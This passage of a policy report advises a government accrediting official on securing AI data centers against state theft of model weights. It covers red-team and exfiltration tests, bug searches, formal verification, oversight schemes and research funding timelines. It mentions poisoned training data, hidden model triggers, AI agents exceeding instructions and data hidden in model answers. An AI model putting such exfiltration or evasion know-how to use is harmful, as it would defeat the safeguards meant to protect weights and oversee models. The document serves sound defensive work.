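| Red team with insider help | Whether later defenses hold once the first ones fail | Several insiders, altered hardware |
| Search for listening devices | Active or reachable devices | A device switched off during the search |
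| Formal proof | A component obeys its specification | A wrong specification, faulty hardware |
| Attestation | Which software a chip reports | A stolen signing key |

### How intruders stayed inside audited systems

Federal agencies have to assess and authorize their computer systems, and inspectors general review how well they do it. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the government's clearance files, reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that year were running without it. OPM had expelled one intruder that May after watching them for two months, but a second had entered the same month with a contractor's password. The second intruder was still inside when the report came out and stayed until April 2015.

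The SolarWinds compromise of 2020 spread through signed updates, which careful administrators are supposed to install, so missing paperwork does not explain it. The victims included nine federal agencies, among them the Treasury and the Justice Department. The government's intrusion detection system, EINSTEIN, missed the attack because it mainly looked for known threats. Wired later reported that the Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from a SolarWinds server in May 2020 and called in outside experts, but that neither the experts nor SolarWinds worked out the cause.

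| System | Time inside | What revealed the intruders |
|---|---|---|
| OPM clearance files, 2014–15 | About 11 months | An engineer saw traffic to a web address that imitated the agency's name |
| Agencies using SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 9 months | FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, questioned a new phone on an employee's account |
| State Department email in Microsoft's cloud, 2023 | About a month | A custom alert, using logs the department paid extra for |
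| Email at the OCC, the national bank regulator, 2023–25 | About 20 months | An administrator's account behaved oddly toward other people's mailboxes |

In each case, someone discovered the intrusion by following up an oddity in the records, not through a scheduled audit. These were unclassified systems connected to the internet, so this evidence cannot show how often states get into sealed ones, and the table omits undiscovered intrusions. But the cases give an accrediting official reason to test whether the staff would notice an intruder, as well as whether the walls and firewalls are in place.

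### Attacking the site on purpose

In a penetration test, testers look for as many weaknesses as possible in an agreed part of the system. A red team imitates a particular enemy and pursues a goal, such as copying the model's weights, usually without the defenders' knowledge.

Testers often succeed in breaking into government systems. In 2023, a CISA red team worked inside a civilian agency's network for about five months without the agency's security staff noticing. GAO reported in 2018 that a two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and took full control of it within a day. GAO also found that another program had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and that some program officials dismissed test results as unrealistic.

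A successful test attack shows that there is a way into the site, but failed attacks are much harder to interpret. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after 100. If a state made five attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, it would have a 14% chance of getting in at least once.

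Even this assumes the state is no better than the testers. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years. An operation in RAND's top-priority category, with 1,000 experts working for three years, would put in 1,200 times as much, and would also know of flaws and have tools the testers have never seen. AI agents can make many more attempts cheaply, but a thousand runs of one model share blind spots and should count as far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

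Testers can make up for some of the gap by starting with what a state might obtain after years of work. The official could give them the design documents, an administrator's password, an hour alone with a server, or a malicious program signed by the site's engineers. Testing from each starting point shows whether the next layer holds after the previous one has failed, even if the testers don't know how a state would break the first layer.

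The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the best-known test of this kind in its HACMS program. According to the U.S. Army's *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA*, hackers had full access to the systems of an unmanned Boeing helicopter and a commercial quadcopter for months and could not defeat the protection. Brookings' *formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* calls this unusual, since experienced hackers with privileged access almost always find a way in. The result is persuasive because engineers had mathematically verified critical parts of the software, so bad luck and lack of time are not the only possible explanations for the hackers' failure. However, an AI cluster has far more software than a small aircraft, and most of it has not been verified this way.

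Insider tests need secrecy. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant had seen the scenarios before a security exercise, which made their good results unreliable. In 2012 three peace activists cut through the plant's fences and reached the wall of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. Only a few senior people at an AI site should therefore know about a test in advance. Armed guards limit how realistic a test can be. A tester can pose as a dishonest technician fairly safely, but the guards should be warned before anyone climbs the fence at night.

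### Trying to get the weights out

An exfiltration test measures how much data an attacker could send out of the site. Before the real weights arrive, the official could load a dummy file of random numbers as large as the model, give testers control of every server in the weight enclave, and ask them to send out as much of the file as they can. Random numbers do not compress, so the testers cannot shrink the file before sending it, and nothing of value is lost if they succeed.

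With a cap of 10 kilobits per second, at most 108 megabytes can leave in 24 hours. If the receiving team can reconstruct more than that, the cap is faulty or there is another way out. The testers should also try to get data out through maintenance connections, through backup systems and on the disks that technicians carry away.

A test that looks only for large transfers would miss a leak of the site's encryption keys, which are small. The official should therefore put a dummy key in the hardware that stores the real ones and see whether testers who control the servers can extract it. Another team should try to hide data in ordinary-looking answers, with full knowledge of the site's detection method, because a state may have stolen a description of it. A site that stops every hiding method the testers try may still be vulnerable to one they didn't think of.

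### Searching for listening devices

Governments call searches for bugs "technical surveillance countermeasures." Technicians scan for radio signals, X-ray objects, and use a device that sends out radio waves and detects the distinctive echo of electronic parts, even ones that are switched off.

Routine searches can miss a good bug for years. From 1976, American diplomats in Moscow and Leningrad used IBM typewriters that Soviet agents had altered to record what people typed and transmit it in short bursts. Inspectors missed the bugs, partly because the listeners could turn them off during searches. After a warning from an ally, NSA found them in 1984 by replacing the embassy's equipment and X-raying the old machines at its headquarters. It counted 16 altered typewriters.

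These searches are hard to do in a server hall because thousands of machines emit radio noise and all contain electronic parts, so finding nothing on a walk through a running hall proves very little. Technicians should search the empty hall first, record its radio signals, and repeat the measurement as each batch of racks goes in, so that later searches can concentrate on changes. They should also remove a few random machines for close examination elsewhere, which is how NSA found the typewriters.

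### What engineers can prove

RAND's sealed center relies on formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its written specification in every case. The proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they break the specification, so it is especially useful against a state with secret methods. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the gold standard for creating high-assurance software.

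Formal verification has been too expensive for most uses. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes seL4, a small operating system kernel, as the most significant practical achievement in the field. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, the Linux kernel, with some 40 million lines, would take 80,000 person-years. The best-known seL4 proofs also cover only a single processor core, whereas servers have dozens. According to the blog post *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the multi-core version remains unverified because the tools for reasoning about simultaneous processes are missing.

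AI has quickly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to a Wired article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), Google DeepMind proved several central guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks. DeepMind also ran its system on old versions with known flaws, and the system correctly identified those flaws. An accrediting official should ask for the same kind of test, because a method that approves a deliberately broken program can't be trusted to verify the site's software.

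The security company Zellic published a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the most common type of server processor. Leip (2026) explains that working on the finished machine code removes the need to trust the compiler that produced it (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build software for running language models with proofs that its speed optimizations do not change the result.

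RAND is funding an attempt to verify code that already protects networks. Galois' *High Voltage* describes the project, which covers about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up connections for the encryption tool WireGuard. At the rate achieved in verifying the seL4 microkernel, this would take over two person-years, but the project aims to do it in days or weeks. If the attempt fails, Galois promises to document exactly what blocked it.

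| Component | Prospect of a proof | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound counter | Good, because the logic is small | A second cable around it |
| Messages between partitions | Good, as with Signal | Secrets hidden in valid messages |
| Access rules | Done for some products | Someone with legitimate access |
| Operating system kernel | Done for small ones | Multiple cores, hardware faults |
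| Software that runs the model | Under way | The model's own behavior |
| Accelerator drivers and firmware | Poor without the maker's help | Tampered chips |
| The model's answers | None in general | Nobody can fully specify a good answer |

These ratings are a judgment based on the public results, and those in the middle rows could change within a year. The top rows matter most to a government site because they cover the parts that keep the weights inside. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also lists limits on exfiltration among the properties engineers should prove. Some of its authors sell security services, but a small circuit that counts bits is still a sensible place to start.

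The remaining difficulty is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications and modeling the system. Their company sells this kind of work, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also treats specification as a main bottleneck and warns that a bug can go undetected if the specification is subtly wrong. Suppose engineers prove that no more than 10,000 bits per second pass through a certain network port. If a contractor connects a second port for maintenance, the proof is still valid, but the weights can leave through the second port.

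A proof may also cover something other than the installed program. For Cedar, the language AWS uses for access rules, engineers wrote a specification in a proof assistant and tested the working program against it extensively. This testing is strong evidence, but weaker than a proof of the working program. A proof about software also does not stop physical attacks such as memory taps.

A site should also recheck a supplier's proofs itself, on an isolated machine. *ProofStudio* (2026) cites a warning from the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, that merely opening a project can run arbitrary code.

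### Letting outsiders check

Most of this evidence stays with the operator. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes data centers built so that outsiders can verify facts about them. Operators would extend attestation from single chips to the whole building and combine it with access logs and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could view. A regulator could then check continuously whether a lab meets its security requirements, without seeing the weights. Aarne acknowledges that some parts still need research and that nobody has standardized the existing parts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly finds that existing hardware allows some checks on data centers, while others need major investment.

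An outsider seeking evidence that a classified site is secure would most likely be another agency, an ally, or the lab that supplied the model. The lab might more readily let the Navy hold its weights if it regularly received a signed list of the machines that store them. A camera feed is less suitable, because anyone who hacked it could learn the guards' routine and the faces of the staff.

The evidence is also reliable only if the chips' keys are secure. A dishonest operator could use the TEE.fail attack to deceive an outside inspector, so the inspector needs to visit the building to confirm independently which machines are in it.

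### Who signs

At a government site, the accrediting official usually works for the organization that wants the system running and may face pressure to accept a poor result. ICD 503 encourages agencies to reuse each other's assessments, which saves work but can spread one agency's mistakes to others.

At a private lab that follows the SL5 draft, the chief security officer decides whether to approve the site. That officer knows the site well but could be fired for delaying a valuable model. The case of the defense contractor MORSECORP shows the risk of letting companies grade themselves. In 2021 it reported a score of 104 out of 110 on the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements. The next year, a consultant it had hired calculated a score of −142, but the company left the old figure in place for almost another year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims.

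RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American compliance systems, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlined four approaches for private AI labs.

| Approach | Who checks | Penalty for failing | Security, in RAND's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | Government inspectors and penetration testers | Fines or other penalties, suspension of operations | High |
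| Authorization for federal use | Third-party assessor | Loss of authorization | Medium |
| Industry certification | Third-party auditor and industry committee | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the company | Market pressure | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements of break-ins. Only the first approach requires independent government penetration testing, and Mitch and colleagues expect it to protect best against states and burden companies most. Authorization for federal use covers only companies that want government business, so strict rules might drive some of them away. A lab that supplies a military model has already chosen that business, so authorization is a reasonable minimum for the copy of the weights it keeps.

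Any government scheme needs inspectors who understand the machines. A 2026 survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology found that the government cannot verify frontier labs' claims, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Respondents also worried that relying on the industry's expertise could let it shape its own regulation. An agency could borrow testers from another agency and pay them from a budget that the site's managers do not control.

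Accreditation also has to expire. NIST (2026) announced a proof, using logic from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. RAND's fixed-software center is easier to accredit because little changes between tests, but it keeps any flaw that researchers discover later. The official should repeat the relevant tests after a new model, a new type of accelerator, a change in the cap, or a published attack on equipment the site uses.

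### An acceptance list

The official should write down which results count as failure before testing begins, so that nobody can dismiss a bad result as unrealistic afterward. The time limits below are suggestions, and the data limit assumes the 10-kilobit cap.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Pick 50 controls at random and have staff demonstrate them | One exists only on paper |
| Trace every cable that leaves the secure area | One that nobody can explain |
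| Let testers who control the enclave send out a dummy model for 24 hours | More than 108 megabytes arrives |
| Have the same testers attack the key storage | The dummy key gets out |
| Have a cleared technician try to remove a disk, without warning the staff | The disk leaves, or nobody reports it that shift |
| Connect an unlisted server, then one with outdated signed firmware | Either receives the decryption key |
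| Plant traces of an intruder in the logs | Analysts miss them for a day |
| Alter some of one server's answers | Rechecking does not expose it |
| Search the hall before and after the racks arrive | A signal or part that nobody can explain |
| Recheck the proofs and compare them with the installed software | A proof fails, or the versions differ |
| Shut down the main site without warning its users | The backup takes longer than the command can wait |

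## Commissioning the missing research

Acceptance tests can reveal weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix yet. An official with a research budget and a site due in 2029 has to decide which fixes to fund and which to assume won't be available when planning the site.

### Ranking the gaps

The table ranks the main research gaps, with those an official should fund first at the top. The ranking is based on whether a site depends on the result, how long the work would take and whether money would speed it up. The times are rough estimates.

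| Gap | Does a site depend on it? | Likely time | Would money help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working prototype of a sealed center with an outbound cap | Yes | 1–2 years | Yes, most of the work is engineering |
| Measurements of what a loaded AI rack emits | Yes, to choose the shielding | Under a year | Yes |
| Proofs for the devices at the enclave's boundary | Yes | Up to 2 years | Yes |
| Monitoring of accelerator networks | Yes, for training | 2–3 years | Partly, because manufacturers control the equipment |
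| Accelerators that resist physical attack and don't rely on the CPU | Yes, for SL5 | 3–5 years | Only if a chipmaker agrees |
| Reliable detection of poisoned training data | Yes, for training | Unknown | Uncertain |
| Imaging a whole advanced chip | Helpful | More than 5 years | Partly |

Better accelerators would do more for security than a study of emissions, but no budget can deliver them by 2029, so this ranking is not by importance. The emissions study is cheap by comparison. At $30,000 per accelerator, a test rack of 72 costs about $2.2 million, and the agency can use it afterward. The results would help the agency choose shielding for the almost 700 racks at a site with 50,000 accelerators.

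### The published agendas

IAPS looked for attacks that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's resources and fall between the responsibilities of several vendors. It identified side channels, tampering in the hardware supply chain and theft of model weights. It proposes that the Pentagon have DARPA create two program manager positions, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chain security. DARPA's program managers design research programs and choose the teams, so two appointments could influence a lot of work. DARPA does not appear to have announced either position.

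Solving the side-channel problem will take access to chip designs as well as money. IAPS points out that AI chip designs are secret, which makes it hard for independent researchers to study them. A research contract should therefore include the chipmaker, or at least secure its permission to examine the design.

Nevo's proposal, which the think tank IFP published in August 2025, is much larger. It describes a national sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the National Security Council and the White House science office. One part would give CISA or CAISI test facilities where specialists could attack AI hardware and measure its emissions. In another part, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA would work with companies on new security hardware until it reached at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. At that level, engineers have tested the main components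 together in realistic conditions but don't yet have a product.

Nevo also wants the government to license or release its own technology against tampering and emissions. This might be the quickest way to improve commercial chips, because the research already exists. But the government has withheld some of it as too sensitive, and an adversary could buy the improved chips and study them.

For buildings, Nevo would start with a feasibility study, then build small pilot sites that run already trained models, and only then build full-scale SL5 centers. The pilots could handle real government work and, in an emergency, protect a model found to be critical only after it was trained. Nevo expects the full-scale centers to cost tens of billions of dollars but doesn't estimate the cost of the research.

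Thiergart and colleagues have published open questions rather than a research program. They give most weight to private vetting, detecting malicious data, and securing long-distance links. A government site can skip the first. Some of their smaller questions, such as how much shielding a rack needs and how low to set the outbound cap for a given model, require only measurements and a decision.

On its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, the task force's parent organization, promises prototypes of security measures for whole clusters and proposals for joint research with DARPA. The task force has delivered the draft standard and supporting documents, but apparently no public prototype.

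Britain's technology department, AI Security Institute and NCSC run a joint research program. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists eight possible research areas, including adapting cross-domain solutions to AI, making confidential computing more resistant to side channels, and detecting intruders on the fast networks between accelerators, which the American agendas mostly leave out. In January the program asked companies and universities to send information by the end of February and said it would use the answers to plan pilots. It does not seem to have published any results since.

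| Agenda | Who would lead | Timetable | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | DARPA for research, NIST for a standard | Standard in phases, no dates | None in its summary |
| SL5 draft | AI labs and chipmakers | Ready by 2028 or 2029 | None |
| Nevo's sprint | White House, with defense, energy and science agencies | 2–3 years | Tens of billions for construction, none given for research |
| British program | Technology department, AI Security Institute, NCSC | "Near-term" pilots, no dates | None |

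None of these agendas binds an agency or gives officials a research budget they could copy. Congress has imposed one related duty. According to Lawfare, section 6601 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by states. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require official strategies for protecting weights and key research insights from states. The guidance and strategies could help officials choose research projects but would not fund them.

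### What has funding

The public projects closest to the hardware gap are small. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes three of them:

- GUARD ($4.8 million), led by Northrop Grumman, pairs an NVIDIA GPU with a separate security component. The component has to confirm that the surroundings are safe before the GPU may process critical information. The team expects to reach readiness level 5.
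- ARC-V ($7.8 million over three years) is a small processor designed to resist several attacks on memory, including Rowhammer and reading data from chilled memory chips.
- SAMSE ($0.99 million) is an Army survey of the security features and known flaws of advanced chip packages, and of the tools for testing them.

Together they cost $13.6 million, less than 1% of the price of the chips for the site with 50,000 accelerators. GUARD is for equipment in the field and ARC-V is initially for aerospace and defense systems, so a data center could borrow their ideas but probably not the finished parts.

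DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) seemed more promising. In March, it invited proposals for research on cybersecurity, AI models and AI hardware. The technical goals are in a classified addendum, so outsiders cannot tell which gaps the program would close. To read the addendum, bidders needed US citizens with Top Secret clearances and an accredited facility, and each bidder could request access for at most 12 people. Foreign organizations could not take part, which excluded the University of Toronto group that first flipped bits in a GPU's memory and the German center that published StackWarp.

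On June 5, DARPA suspended the solicitation to resolve what it called a system discrepancy and told bidders to stop work, according to G2Xchange's *Bordeaux Program Solicitation* (2026). DARPA may reopen or replace it, but does not seem to have announced a decision since.

DARPA's newest public program in the field, *AI Forge* (2026), is a joint effort with NSF and CAISI to study how models behave. It covers interpretability, control and resistance to malicious inputs. University teams can expect $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). The work could help with poisoned data and AI agents that exceed their instructions, but not with securing chips or buildings.

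IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization, worked on two of the gaps years ago. Its RAVEN program aimed to image every layer of a 10-nanometer chip quickly, and TrojAI looked for hidden triggers in trained models. Both programs led to published methods, but inspectors still cannot image a whole accelerator in a reasonable time, and poisoned data remains a problem. IARPA does not appear to have announced a program on AI data centers.

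The Energy Department has much more money for AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts the department's program for using AI in science at $5 billion, but the department does not seem to have published how much of this will go to security research. NIST has written a draft analysis and organized a workshop. The workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) includes talks on confidential computing from Qualcomm and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, so some of the relevant research is happening inside companies.

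Philanthropy also pays for some of this research. RAND funded its design for sealed inference centers with gifts, grants and its own income. AI labs contribute staff time to the SL5 Task Force, and Anthropic helped write a guide to confidential inference, but no lab seems to publish a budget for this research. Classified programs may be far larger than any of the public ones.

The Pentagon requested $4.2 billion for fiscal 2027 to build "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", about 300 times the combined cost of GUARD, ARC-V and SAMSE. According to the news site Defence Blog, the program had no funding in the two previous years. The whole request depends on reconciliation, a budget procedure outside the annual spending bills, so the program gets nothing if Congress does not pass a reconciliation bill.

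Regular research funding is also late. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft for committee use on November 15. While the Pentagon runs on temporary funding, it normally cannot start new programs. An official who wants results by 2029 should therefore look for an existing program to expand, and could start with the emissions study because it is small.

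### Counting back from 2029

Suppose the intelligence agency's training site has to open at the end of 2029. If acceptance tests take six months, the racks and staff have to be in place by July 2029. The next table counts back from that date, using the current average of 243 days for a contractor's Top Secret clearance plus six months to train the operators. The other times are assumptions: three to four years from a chip's basic design to delivery, two and a half years for large transformers, two years for construction, and one year for an order of accelerators.

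| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Give chip designers new security requirements | Between July 2025 and July 2026 |
| Construction supervisors apply for clearances | End of October 2026 |
| Order large transformers | January 2027 |
| Decide on shielding and layout | Spring 2027 |
| Start construction | July 2027 |
| Operators apply for clearances | May 2028 |
| Order accelerators | July 2028 |
| Finish boundary devices and their software | July 2029 |

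The first two dates have already passed. The agency can still borrow cleared supervisors from other projects, but it will have to buy accelerators whose basic design is already fixed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers can influence a chipmaker's product plan only if they approach the company while the architecture is still open. Requirements sent today would reach delivered hardware around 2030, in time for the site's first replacement machines.

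Transformers could become the next problem. A 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, predicted that delivery times for Chinese-made transformers and generators would lengthen as China kept more for itself. The report also described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The public version omits the details, so outsiders can't check the estimate. But a spare transformer would protect the site against both delays and sabotage, and Nevo suggests that the government consider a national reserve of critical parts.

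Bordeaux would miss the 2029 deadline even if DARPA revived it soon. The plan has a three-month security startup followed by two 18-month phases. If teams started in January 2027, they would finish in April 2030, and a possible transition year would end in April 2031. The first phase would end in October 2028, so early results could still improve software and boundary devices but would come too late to change the building or the chips.

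Nevo's sprint would finish only slightly before or after its results are needed. If it had begun when IFP published the proposal, it would end between August 2027 and August 2028, but the government does not seem to have launched it as a single program. If it started in January 2027, it would end between January 2029 and January 2030.

| Missing result | Ready for a 2029 site? | What the site can do without it |
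|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that resist physical attack | No | Rely on the weight enclave, the outbound cap, guards and a list of approved machines |
| Detection of poisoned data | Unlikely | Adapt a finished model and choose data sources carefully |
| Imaging of whole chips | No | Pick racks at random from commercial stock and inspect a sample |
| Monitoring of accelerator networks | Possibly | Share the network with nobody and keep the cluster in one building |
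| Emissions of a loaded rack | Yes, if the work starts now | Build a shielded hall and use fully shielded racks for machines that hold keys |

These substitutes protect weights better than they protect against sabotage through poisoned data. The agency should therefore keep funding detection research even though it cannot count on a result by 2029.

The Navy has more time because its assistant needs only a few dozen racks in an existing hall. It could run a small prototype in 2027 and 2028 and still change the design before opening. The Navy also does not train the model, so it does not need most of the work on accelerator networks.

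### Whether to start with a few sites, a standard or the whole industry

RAND and Nevo would both start with prototypes that only run finished models. The timeline is a good argument for this, since a prototype could be running within one to two years. But if every agency builds its own version before a standard exists, later sites may need expensive changes.

IAPS puts a security standard first on its list. The standard would begin with current best practice and add stricter levels later, up to protection against state attackers. Governments could then write it into purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to prove their security to insurers and customers. It would be most useful to officials who have to buy from several suppliers. However, standards take time to develop. The White House asked for one in July 2025, and a year later NIST had only a draft analysis, while the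 SL5 Task Force, RAND and CAISI each presented a separate standard, overlay or framework at NIST's workshop.

In *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI calls on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or water, and on Congress to authorize minimum security rules for it. Only a few companies build the models on which other sectors rely, so one flaw can spread to many users. Minimum rules would not stop a state's best team, but they could improve a lab's protection of its own copy of a military model. Nevo doubts that labs will do enough voluntarily, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind competitors that spend less on security. ARI also wants more money for security research.

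The best choice depends on which copy of the secret is easiest to steal. The Navy's assistant uses weights that the lab also holds, so better security at the lab may protect them more than a stronger Navy building would. The intelligence agency's model and top-secret training data exist only at its own site, where industry-wide rules would add little protection.

For an official with a 2029 deadline, a prototype is the best first purchase. It would provide measurements that the people writing a standard now lack, such as how often repairs interrupt a sealed center and how low a cap users will accept. Meanwhile, the official can put basic security terms into the contract with the lab without waiting for Congress.

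There is also pressure to skip the research. ARI quotes a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The military already uses AI on classified data for targeting, so waiting for a perfect center would leave that work on less secure systems. A pilot could take over some of it within a year or two. If analysts refused to use the pilot, the agency would find out before spending billions on the full-scale site.
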